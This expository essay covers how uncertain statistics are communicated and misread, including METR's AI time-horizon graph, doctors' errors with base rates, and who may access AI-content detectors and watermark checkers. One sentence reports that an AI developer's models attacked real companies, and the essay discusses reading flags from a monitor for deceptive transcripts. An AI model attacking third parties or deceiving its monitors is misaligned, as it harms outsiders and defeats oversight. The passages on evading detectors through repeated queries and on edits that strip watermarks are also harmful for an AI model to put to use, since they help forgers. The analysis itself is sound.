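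The pattern also held for migration statistics, a politically contested topic. People with negative views of immigration trusted these statistics less in general but reacted to the stated uncertainty much as everyone else did. In October 2019, the team also tested three versions of a live BBC News article about unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" made the 3.9% figure seem slightly less certain without reducing trust in it or in the statisticians. The 1,531 participants chose to answer a survey partway through the article, so the result may not hold for readers who skim.

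Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*). Participants read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care, and some also saw a range of 10% to 34%. The range slightly lowered trust in the number and had no effect on trust in the source, while a vague warning lowered both. A second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, found similarly small effects when predictions of future deaths included a range.

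Kerr and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths reported less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. In another study, ranges made the source seem more honest to most participants but less honest to a small group. The experiments mostly used official statistics, and readers might be more suspicious of a company that publishes a wide range for the danger of its own product. Repeated false alarms could also have effects that do not appear after a single article.

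Readers may keep their trust partly because they pay little attention to how wide a range is. Van der Bles and colleagues halved and doubled the interval around the unemployment figure, and readers found the number about equally uncertain each time. They may not have known what counts as a wide range for unemployment. The word "estimated" had even less effect, since people who saw it rated the number no less certain than people who saw the number alone. Evaluators therefore need to explain what a wide interval leaves uncertain, as well as report its two ends.

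### How caveats get lost on the way to a headline

Every participant in these experiments saw the caveat. In ordinary life, a finding may pass through a press office, a reporter and a headline writer before it reaches the public. In a 2014 study of health research, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared British universities' press releases with the original papers and the resulting news stories. Exaggeration was much more common in news stories when the press release was already exaggerated. The study was observational, so it doesn't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration, but it suggests that institutions should check their own announcements before blaming journalists.

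Journalists also remove uncertainty from what they report. An Italian meteorologist told Gigerenzer and colleagues that meteorologists gave percentages, but reporters turned these into a statement that it would or would not rain. In 2013, the IPCC found it "extremely likely" that humans were causing global warming, and explained in a footnote to its summary that the phrase meant a probability above 95%. *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* gave readers a number, but an ABC News report used only the phrase, according to Mother Jones. In the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, van der Bles said that very uncertain estimates "get reported as absolutes", and that people may resent it if they end up feeling misled.

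An editor can easily cut a caveat that sits in its own sentence. Uncertainty would be harder to remove if the report gave only a range, with no central figure. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this format by reporting that unemployment had fallen "by between 17,000 and 215,000". Readers trusted that version less than a single number, but a central figure followed by the same range did not clearly reduce their trust. Neither version significantly reduced trust in the civil servants behind the statistics. When a result is that uncertain, it may be worth losing some trust in the number to make the range harder for editors to cut.

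### METR's time-horizon graph

METR's time-horizon graph is a well-known AI evaluation result that readers often misunderstand. It plots models' release dates against the length of the tasks they can do, measured by how long those tasks take people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates. AI agents then make six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve that predicts their chance of success from the human time. The curve can be written as

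$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon. A task with $t = h$ has a predicted success rate of one half.

OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.8 and a success rate of about 66% on one-hour tasks, so a model described as having a two-hour horizon would fail about a third of them. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so the 50% doesn't mean that it had an even chance on every task at the horizon.

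METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which it added in December 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the upper end was about 11 times the lower. One of the original paper's main authors, in a METR post about nine months after the paper, admitted to having "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The post corrected several common beliefs:

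- *The horizon is how long an AI can work alone.* It measures the human labour a task requires, and AI agents usually finish much faster.
- *A model can take over any task shorter than its horizon.* Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time.
- *The figure applies to all kinds of work.* Horizons for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter.
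- *Doubling the horizon doubles the amount of automation.* A better model may need help less often but fail in more complicated ways, so that each failure takes a person longer to fix.
- *Small gaps between models matter.* The measurements are too imprecise for anyone to care whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

Only the last of these beliefs comes from ignoring the range. The others are mistakes about what the time horizon measures, and people would still make them even if METR could eliminate its error bars.

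Coverage of the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, made both errors. AI Newspaper Today's *Claude Opus 4.6 Goes Exponential on METR Benchmark, Completing 14-Hour Human Tasks* gave the 50% horizon of 14.5 hours, then said the model could "reliably" complete tasks of that length. Thompson (2026), in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, first described the model as able to complete tasks that take people more than 14 hours, with no success rate or range. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives the interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. It also includes a count that is easier to understand: of 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably.

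A reader who sees such a wide interval might make the opposite mistake and conclude that METR knows nothing. But the long-run trend is much more certain than any single point on it, because models' horizons have grown from seconds to hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend could still change if METR's stronger human testers tended to do the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

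Equal steps up the time-horizon graph also do not always represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

By early 2026 METR's test was becoming too easy for the latest models. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged that even an enlarged set had relatively few tasks that these models could not do. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November. It includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue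 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizons of the latest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, have reached about a working week and are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The headline again leaves out the success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that projections based on the graph also exaggerate what AI can do in real jobs. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, these projections are 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI measured on its own internal work and 41 times longer than Google's. A gap that large is a reason not to apply the figure to work unlike METR's tasks, but it does not show that METR measured its own tasks badly.

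METR's policy is to release an estimate once the model is public and it has a figure it "can stand behind". It still published a figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, the same day it added the warning about long horizons. METR also publishes its analysis code and raw data, so people without special access can test how fragile the estimates are. If it had shown its results only to vetted experts, headline writers would have had less to misquote, but outsiders like ErnestScribbler could not have checked the trend.

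## Do experts read uncertain results better?

Keeping uncertain results among experts prevents misunderstanding only if experts misread them less often than other people do. Psychologists and medical researchers have tested doctors, scientists and statisticians, and sometimes gave students the same questions. On questions about probability, the experts did little better than the students. Expertise helps more when a question depends on knowledge of the subject, though many experts know less about base rates than an outsider would assume.

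### Doctors and positive test results

In 1978, Ward Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard Medical School's teaching hospitals about a test for a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. The test has a false positive rate of 5%. How likely is someone who tests positive to have the disease, if you know nothing about the person's symptoms? The answer is about 2%, because about 50 healthy people test positive for every sick person who does. Only 18% of respondents gave that answer, while 45% said 95%, according to Cosmides and Tooby (1996).

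Arjun Manrai and colleagues repeated the question word for word at one hospital in 2014. Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* reports that 14 of 61 people (23%) answered correctly, including six of 25 attending physicians and two of 10 medical students. The most common answer was again 95%.

The question is partly to blame. It omits the share of sick people the test detects, a definition of "false positive rate" and whether the person was randomly sampled. Cosmides and Tooby point out that 2% is correct only under particular assumptions about these gaps. The undefined term probably matters most, because anyone who takes it to mean that 5% of positive results are wrong will logically conclude that 95% are right. The missing detection rate can't explain the popular answer of 95%, because the correct figure would be below 2% if the test missed some cases.

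Doctors can misread test results even when they are given most of the information they need. David Eddy told 100 physicians that 1% of patients like theirs have breast cancer, and that a mammogram detects about 80% of cancers but wrongly indicates cancer in about 10% of patients with benign lesions. *The Psychology of Good Judgment* (Gigerenzer, 1996) reports that 95 of the 100 put the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram at about 75%, ten times the correct figure.

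More recent results are little better. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave eight such problems to 30 German hospital doctors and 56 psychology and medical students. Depending on the problem, 65% to 93% of participants got it wrong. They also rated their certainty, giving a score from −4 (wrong and very certain) to +4 (right and very certain). Doctors averaged −0.55 and students −0.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

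Experience within the profession seemed to matter more. Specialists and senior doctors averaged −0.15, compared with −1.24 for junior doctors, although the two groups had only 19 and 11 members. Even the senior group got a problem about a coronavirus test wrong 89.5% of the time. The negative scores point to a risk in disclosing results only to experts. Experts who are confidently wrong are unlikely to look for help, and nobody outside the group would have the evidence to correct them.

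Doctors can also misunderstand what a statistic measures, as many people did with the chance of rain. Odette Wegwarth and colleagues (2012) described two imaginary cancer screening tests to American primary care physicians in two surveys, one of 297 physicians and one of 115. According to the internists' newsletter I.M. Matters (2012), one test improved five-year survival and found more cancers early, while the other reduced deaths from cancer. Only the fall in deaths is good evidence that screening saves lives. Five-year survival is the share of patients still alive five years after diagnosis, so earlier diagnosis can raise it even if every patient dies on the same day as before.

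Yet 69% of the physicians recommended the test with better survival, and only 23% recommended the one that reduced deaths. The size of the numbers may explain part of that gap, because survival rose from 68% to 99% while deaths fell only from 2 to 1.6 per 1,000 people. But it doesn't explain why 76% said, when asked a general question, that better survival proves screening saves lives.

### Scientists, confidence intervals and p-values

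Researchers who use confidence intervals misinterpret them too. Rink Hoekstra and colleagues (2014) told 120 researchers, 442 first-year students and 34 master's students, all in psychology, that an experiment had produced a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.4. Participants marked six statements about the interval as true or false. All six were false, including the claim that the true mean had a 95% chance of lying between 0.1 and 0.4. On average, the researchers marked 3.45 statements as true and the first-year students marked 3.51, although the students had not yet taken a course in statistical inference. Only 3% of the researchers marked all six as false.

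Jeff Miller and Rolf Ulrich objected in 2016 that some of the statements are true on a reasonable reading. The most tempting mistake may also do little harm, because someone who reads a model's score as "probably between 74% and 89%" will usually make the same decision as someone who knows the textbook definition. The study is therefore better evidence that researchers can't define a confidence interval than that they make bad decisions with one.

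Blakeley McShane and David Gal studied a mistake with more serious consequences. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. Researchers conventionally call a result "statistically significant" when its p-value is below 0.05. McShane and Gal showed researchers a summary of a medical study in which one group of patients had lived longer on average than the other, and asked which group had lived longer. The summary included the averages, so the p-value had no bearing on the answer. But when the p-value was above 0.05, many researchers no longer said that the first group had lived longer. In a 2017 paper, McShane and Gal found the same tendency among authors published in a leading statistics journal.

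Statisticians may have answered wrongly because they were considering whether the treatment works for patients in general, a more interesting question than the one they were asked. Their errors could still do harm. In McShane and Gal's earlier surveys, researchers were less likely to treat results as a simple yes or no when they had to make a decision, especially one that affected them personally, but the tendency did not disappear. If novices did somewhat better on a biology task with a model's help, with a p-value of 0.08, a panel of experts might record "no effect", while an untrained reader would see a small and doubtful effect.

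### Knowledge of base rates and of how tests fail

Weather forecasters show that experts can learn to judge probabilities well. In 1977, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler reported that when forecasters in Chicago gave a certain chance of rain, it rained about that often. Forecasters make the same kind of judgement every day and soon learn whether they were right. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that it deserves trust only where events follow regular patterns and experts get enough feedback to learn them.

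Doctors seldom get such clear feedback, and many misjudge how common diseases are. In a survey of 414 family physicians in Istanbul, the median estimate of the chance that a patient had breast cancer, before any test, was 10%, while the evidence suggested 0.2%, according to *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*. For cervical cancer, the median estimate was 5%, compared with 0.01% in the evidence. Medical Xpress (2021) describes an American study of 553 practitioners whose estimates of disease were also far from the scientific ones. An expert who starts from a base rate 50 times too high will misread a positive result even if they do the arithmetic correctly.

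Someone with the right background can still catch errors that other specialists miss. In March 2014, *Nature Medicine* published a paper on a blood test that predicted Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment with over 90% accuracy. Commentators, including the pharmacologist David Colquhoun on his blog, soon calculated that if 1% of the people tested go on to develop the disease, about 92% of the positive results from a 90% accurate test are wrong. Neither the paper nor the news coverage had mentioned this problem, according to Science News. The case supports the value of expertise, but it also counts against disclosing results only to experts. The researchers behind the test were specialists too, and critics could correct them only because they had published.

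An engineer who has read hundreds of flags from one monitor has had practice with feedback, much like a weather forecaster, and knows roughly how many turn out to be real. She may also know which faults in a test set-up tend to produce strange results. But nobody has had similar practice in judging the risk of an AI catastrophe. Anthropic had inside knowledge and still published a wrong explanation of why its models had attacked real companies. Part of the engineer's advantage comes from her access to past cases, and the developer could give outsiders much of the same advantage by publishing how many earlier flags turned out to be real.

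### How far AI safety researchers agree

If experts can read a result reliably, two of them should usually reach the same conclusion. No published experiment seems to have tested this with uncertain AI evaluation results, but *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) has related data. It tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research, using human judgements for comparison. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by a Claude model. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

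Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers in the other pair 53% of the time, and afterwards 49%. Chance would give 50%. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68%, only when a researcher reported strong confidence after discussion, which happened in only 65 of the 353 comparisons.

Baig and colleagues built their final test from 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with those choices an estimated 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Because Baig and colleagues chose clear cases, these figures are a poor guide to how often experts would agree about a borderline result.

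The recorded discussions help explain why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. In 17% one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct misreadings and fill gaps in knowledge, but it can't settle how a technique will perform in untested conditions.

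Unlike an evaluation result, a research proposal contains no measurements, and even perfect readers could prefer different proposals because their priorities differ. The disagreements about facts are more relevant, because evaluators must also guess how a model's behaviour in a test will carry over to real use. The experiment included no members of the public, so it can't show whether experts would do better. It does suggest that a developer should not rely on one vetted expert's opinion of an ambiguous finding, and should ask each expert how confident they are.

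### Forecasts of AI progress

Readers of a capability result often want to know what the next model will do. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared about 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still expected too little progress, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters' skill with probabilities apparently did not make up for knowing less about AI.

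Yet the experts' lead could be small compared with the error that every group shared. Todd predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026. His forecast was well above the average for experts, for superforecasters and for the public, but models reached 53% a year early. Each group's average was therefore at least 30 points too low, while the averages differed from one another by at most 23 points.

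Experts also made some very large errors. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

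Forecasts over shorter periods have sometimes been much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the median forecasts in a survey with the actual results at the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, a hacking test, by 20 percentage points.

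Todd's comparison covers one period in which AI advanced unusually fast, so it favours anyone who was optimistic about AI, whether from knowledge or enthusiasm. Someone who underestimates next year's models may still interpret this year's test correctly. The comparison is some reason to consult AI specialists about what a result implies for the future, but not to treat their forecasts as settled.

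### Does presentation matter more than the audience?

The doctors who failed Eddy's question had to combine three percentages. Natural frequencies turn the same information into counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer, and eight of those test positive. Of the other 990, 99 also test positive. So of the 107 women with a positive result, eight have cancer. The reader needs only the two counts of positive results, because these already reflect the base rate:

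$$\frac{8}{8+99} \approx 7.5\%.$$

Other kinds of counts don't help in this way. Gigerenzer warns against giving each rate its own round denominator, such as 800 in 1,000 for detection and 100 in 1,000 for false alarms, because the reader still has to bring in the base rate separately. If an AI developer wrote only "our monitor flags 20 of every 1,000 honest transcripts," readers couldn't tell how much to trust a flag.

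Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage tested natural frequencies, which state risks as counts, on 48 Munich doctors with an average of 14 years' experience. Each doctor worked on two diagnostic problems with percentages and two with natural frequencies. One clinic director added the mammogram's detection rate to its false positive rate and got a 90% chance of cancer. When he saw a problem in counts, he said "That's so easy" and solved it.

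Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs (2017) pooled the results of 35 articles on natural frequencies in a meta-analysis. The table shows their averages beside the results for students and doctors.

| Study | Participants | Correct with percentages | Correct with natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmides and Tooby | Stanford students | 12% | 56% |
| Gigerenzer | Students | 16% | 46–50% |
| Gigerenzer | Munich doctors | 10% | 46% |
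| McDowell and Jacobs | Many groups, pooled | 4% | 24% |

Changing the format raised scores by 20 to 44 percentage points. The differences between audiences were much smaller. With percentages, the Munich doctors scored six points below the students, and the Harvard group in 1978 scored six points above the Stanford students who later answered the same question. These comparisons are rough, because the two groups in Gigerenzer's studies solved different sets of problems and Stanford students are not typical of the public.

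Part of the largest gain also came from clearer wording, because Cosmides and Tooby filled gaps in the Harvard question when they rewrote it with counts. But clarifying the question while keeping percentages did not produce scores as high. When they also asked students to work out the intermediate counts one by one, 76% answered correctly.

Even with natural frequencies, about three-quarters of the answers in McDowell and Jacobs's pooled data were wrong. Hefter and colleagues note that the benefit of natural frequencies depends on readers' education and skill with numbers. Short training can help. Gigerenzer describes a computer tutorial of less than two hours that taught people to turn probabilities into counts. People who took it scored twice as well as those who learned the standard formula, and still had all of the improvement five weeks later.

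Readers of a published evaluation shouldn't have to do the calculation. Participants in these experiments had to work out the answer themselves, but an evaluator can write, "About 90 of these 2,088 flags are probably real." If nobody knows the base rate, the evaluator can give the answer for several possible rates. For the engineer's monitor, about 4 of every 100 flags would be real if 1 transcript in 1,000 were deceptive, and about 31 if 1 in 100 were. The public can understand both figures, but only someone who has seen how earlier flags turned out can choose between them.

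## Who should be able to see the scores of AI-content detectors?

An AI-content detector estimates whether AI produced a text, image, recording or video. Teachers, editors and moderators act on these estimates, often without knowing the tool's error rate. Developers must decide who can use their detectors and which results to show. Some have restricted results because the results were unreliable, but none of the disclosure schemes for AI evaluations restricts results for that reason.

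### What a 60% score means

Some detectors are classifiers, programs that learn from human and AI examples to recognise the traces that generators leave, such as odd shadows in a video or unusually predictable wording in an essay. They usually return a score or a label such as "likely AI". Other detectors look for a mark that the generator added on purpose, such as a watermark hidden in the words, pixels or sound, or signed data attached to the file. These detectors usually report only whether they found the mark.

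A score of 60% means different things on different detectors. On Turnitin, plagiarism-checking software that many universities use, it means the software attributes 60% of the text to AI. On other tools, it is the program's confidence that AI wrote the text, and the developer may never have checked how often the program is right at that level.

Even when a developer has checked a detector's scores, the chance that an essay with a given score is AI-written depends on the base rate, the share of all essays that are AI-written. Suppose a developer tests a detector on equal numbers of human and AI essays, and 60% of the essays that score about 60% turn out to be AI-written. In a class where one essay in ten is AI-written, an essay with that score has only about a 14% chance of being AI-written. Where one in a hundred is, the chance is about 1.5%. Teachers and outside experts rarely know the base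 rate.

### Errors outside the laboratory

Error rates from a developer's own tests often don't carry over to real files. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) describes a competition Facebook funded to detect deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered recordings of people. The leading entry was right about 83% of the time on clips Facebook had made for the contest, but about 57% of the time on real users' videos, where it dropped to 905th place. The best entry on users' videos was right about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for flipping a coin.

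Ordinary file handling explains part of the gap. Social media and messaging apps compress uploads, which blurs the traces that classifiers look for. In *TRIED*, anlen and Wojciak report that one detector correctly labelled an AI-generated image, then called it authentic after someone cropped it or lowered its resolution. Background music and overlapping voices cause similar problems in audio. Classifiers also do worse on kinds of material missing from their training data. Experts could not get a conclusive result on a walkie-talkie recording from Sudan's civil war, because radio speech has different frequencies from the training examples. Popular training sets consisted mostly of white faces, and detectors were more likely to label footage of non-white people as fake.

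A classifier will also probably miss the output of a new generator that was not in its training data. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) adds that many detectors look for faces, so they are of little use on footage of explosions or fires, which is common in wars.

AI-text detectors have wrongly flagged writing by non-native English speakers. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of the essays as AI-written. Most of the detectors relied on how predictable the wording was, and people writing in a second language tend to choose common words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the share labelled AI-written fell to about 12%.

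Newer detectors can be much better. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas (2025) tested three commercial text detectors and one open-source detector, and found error rates close to zero for the best commercial one, Pangram. The open-source detector did far worse. A score of 60% therefore tells readers very little unless they know which detector produced it.

### Why watermarks are different

A watermark detector doesn't have to guess what AI writing looks like. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, explains several methods, including one that uses a "green list". In a simple version, a secret key splits the possible next words into two equal halves at each step, and the model leans towards the green half. Human writing lands on green words about half the time by luck. For a passage of $T$ words with $g$ green ones, the detector calculates

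$$z = \frac{g - T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}.$$

To limit false alarms to 1%, the detector reports a watermark only when $z$ is above about 2.33. A 200-word passage must therefore contain at least 117 green words (58.5%), and a 400-word passage at least 224 (56%), so a faint watermark is easier to find in a longer passage. Editing weakens the signal because the editor's words favour neither half of the vocabulary.

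OpenAI's watermark uses a different system, but its results follow the same pattern. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and in about 95% of passages twice as long. The target false positive rate was 1%. Detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics, where a writer has less choice of words. Changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17%.

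Even a correct detection does not prove that an AI wrote the text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that text can carry the mark because someone used Claude to proofread, translate or summarise it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that a press release that a person drafted and Claude tidied up could carry an AI signature. A student who asked Claude to fix her grammar could therefore face an accusation based on a true positive, which a lower false positive rate would not prevent.

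### The detection dilemma

Leibowicz and colleagues described a "detection dilemma" in which a detector becomes easier to evade as more people can use it. A forger with unlimited access can make small changes to a fake and resubmit it until one version passes. If a detector catches 99.9% of fakes and each attempt is independent, this takes about 1,000 attempts on average. A forger who learns from the results may need fewer.

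Forgers can do more with some kinds of access than with others. After a workshop with about 50 organisations, held by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, and the human rights group WITNESS, Stray, Ovadya and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology*, set out six levels, from most to least open:

1. *Everything.* Users get the source code, the training data and the working program, so they can improve the detector or look for its blind spots.
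2. *A program to run at home.* Nobody can see or limit how often a user tests it.
3. *An open online service.* Anyone can upload a file, but the operator can monitor use and cut people off.
4. *A secured online service.* Only vetted users have accounts, and the operator can suspend an account that behaves suspiciously.
5. *Detection on demand.* People without access send a file to an allied group that has it.
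6. *Developer only.*

Complete secrecy also has drawbacks. Leibowicz and colleagues argue that if developers share too little, fewer researchers will work on detection and most defenders will miss the latest advances. They recommend "goldilocks exposure", in which a few trusted bodies hold the strongest detectors, while organisations that support journalists offer weaker versions and limit the number of queries. Files that could do more harm would go to stronger detectors.

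Both papers acknowledge that this arrangement favours people with the right connections. Large technology companies build most of the best detectors, while journalists, courts and campaign groups mostly use what others give them. Small newsrooms in poor countries are the least likely to know anyone with access or to have staff who can interpret the output. Leibowicz and colleagues note the counterargument that unequal access may be better than detectors that no longer work for anyone. Stray and colleagues propose training, local vetting organisations and a clear route for sending files to better-equipped groups. Both papers suggest First Draft, a non-profit that fought misinformation, for the vetting role. It closed in 2022, so newsrooms relying on it for access would have had to find another sponsor.

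The dilemma is about helping attackers, mainly through repeated queries, rather than about people misreading results. A forger learns something about one clip from a published verdict, but far less than from 1,000 free attempts. The dilemma therefore justifies limiting how often people can use a detector, but gives much less reason to hide a result from the person it concerns.

### An expert reading instead of a score

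In March 2023, WITNESS launched the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which offers detection on demand. Fact-checkers, journalists and civil society groups send in files they can't authenticate themselves. Forensic specialists examine each file with their own tools, and WITNESS explains their findings in plain language, along with anything that may have affected the result, such as background noise. According to anlen and Wojciak, fact-checkers often tell WITNESS that they struggle to interpret confidence scores.

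The experts have corrected some errors that would have remained in a raw score. When a recording of Ghana's president circulated before an election, one of their tools wrongly flagged it, and the analysts noticed the mistake. In a Mexican case, journalists had tried several public detectors on an original photo and a deepfake of it. The tools contradicted one another, and one flagged the original. The force's specialists, who had better tools, found conclusively that the disputed image was manipulated. In Bolivia, a native Spanish-speaking linguist used speech rhythm and grammar to help confirm that a supposed recording of former president Evo Morales was genuine, as Wojciak and anlen report.

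Experts' tools also fail on many files. WITNESS reports that in 36% of the cases it analysed, some of the most advanced tools gave no reliable result, often because of heavy compression or unrepresentative training data. These cases were unusually difficult, so the rate for ordinary files is probably lower. The figure counts missing or unreliable tool results, not errors in the experts' final opinions.

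Human experts also can't always check the tools' results. When they didn't know the language or local context, they had to rely on the tools alone and could not spot false results. Some declined to watch extremely graphic footage from a human rights group and again relied on the software. Proving that a recording is genuine is harder still. Experts confirmed that a video of a Ghanaian vice-presidential candidate was authentic after he had dismissed it as a deepfake, but they struggled to show the evidence for that conclusion.

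An expert explanation takes much more work than a score, so fewer people can get one. In *Expression of interest*, a form for prospective members, WITNESS made the expansion of its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force depend on its own resources and its partners' capacity. The force can help with a disputed recording before an election, but a similar panel couldn't read every flagged essay at a university.

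### What OpenAI, Turnitin and Google did

In January 2023, OpenAI released a free public classifier that sorted writing into five labels, from "very unlikely" to "likely" AI-generated. The company reported that the classifier gave the top label to 26% of AI-written texts and 9% of human-written ones. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 essays were AI-written, it would have correctly flagged 26 and wrongly flagged 81, so only about a quarter of its flags would have been right. OpenAI told users not to rely on it as their main evidence, then withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

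Turnitin released its AI detector to teaching staff in April 2023. It soon found that false positives were more common when the software attributed less than 20% of a document to AI, and put an asterisk beside those scores as a warning. In July 2024 it removed the numbers, so that a result from 1% to 19% appears only as an asterisk. The company decided that these scores were too unreliable to show even to trained staff.

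Google widened access to checks for SynthID, its watermark for AI-generated content, in stages. In May 2025, *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) announced a checking portal for early testers, with a waiting list for journalists, media professionals and researchers. That November, Google opened image checks to everyone who used its chatbot, as it announced in *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. The portal opened worldwide on 7 October 2026, according to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026). It also recognises SynthID marks from OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. Users must log in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, which shuts out some people but could help Google notice repeated queries.

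Opening the portal slowly did not prevent attacks on the watermark. Before it opened to everyone, the European Broadcasting Union was already warning that internet users had built tools they claimed could remove SynthID marks.

Two days before Google opened its portal, OpenAI announced a watermark for text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the European Union, where the law requires AI companies to make generated text identifiable by machine. Researchers and expert organisations can apply for approval to use the detector, but the public can't. Rijo quotes the company's reason as "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* also describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations". Anthropic similarly lets anyone check a file for Claude's signed data, but only eligible organisations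 can test text for its watermark.

| Tool | First users | Access in late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text classifier | Public, January 2023 | Withdrawn in July 2023 | One of five labels |
| Turnitin AI detector | Teaching staff, April 2023 | Staff at subscribing institutions | Share of text attributed to AI; asterisk for 1–19% |
| Google SynthID Detector | Selected testers, May 2025 | Anyone with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account | Whether and where it finds a watermark |
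| OpenAI image and audio checker | Public, May 2026 (audio from July) | Public | Any marks it finds |
| OpenAI text-watermark detector | Approved researchers and expert organisations, October 2026 | Same | Whether it finds a watermark |
| Claude text-watermark detector | Eligible organisations | Same | Whether it finds a watermark |

By late 2026 Google and OpenAI had opened their image and audio detectors to the public. A detected mark in these media is strong evidence, and Simons writes that a SynthID mark in a media file "almost guarantees" that AI generated it. Text detection results are easier to lose or misinterpret, and OpenAI and Anthropic limited their text detectors to approved users. Reliability may not be the only reason, since labs also want to protect the secret keys behind their watermarks. But OpenAI's stated reason for restricting access is that the results may be wrong.

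The public tools reduce misreading mainly by limiting what they claim. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company's image checker gives no verdict when it finds no mark, because marks can disappear. Google's chatbot can report that it found a watermark in seconds 10 to 20 of the audio and none in the picture. A user can understand that without knowing how to read a probability. One criterion in the European Commission's (2026) study of text-marking techniques was how easily people could check a mark and "correctly interpret" the response.

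### Did hiding weak scores help the accused?

Universities process so many essays that even a low error rate produces many false accusations. Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before, and calculated that the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 of them at the 1% false positive rate Turnitin claimed.

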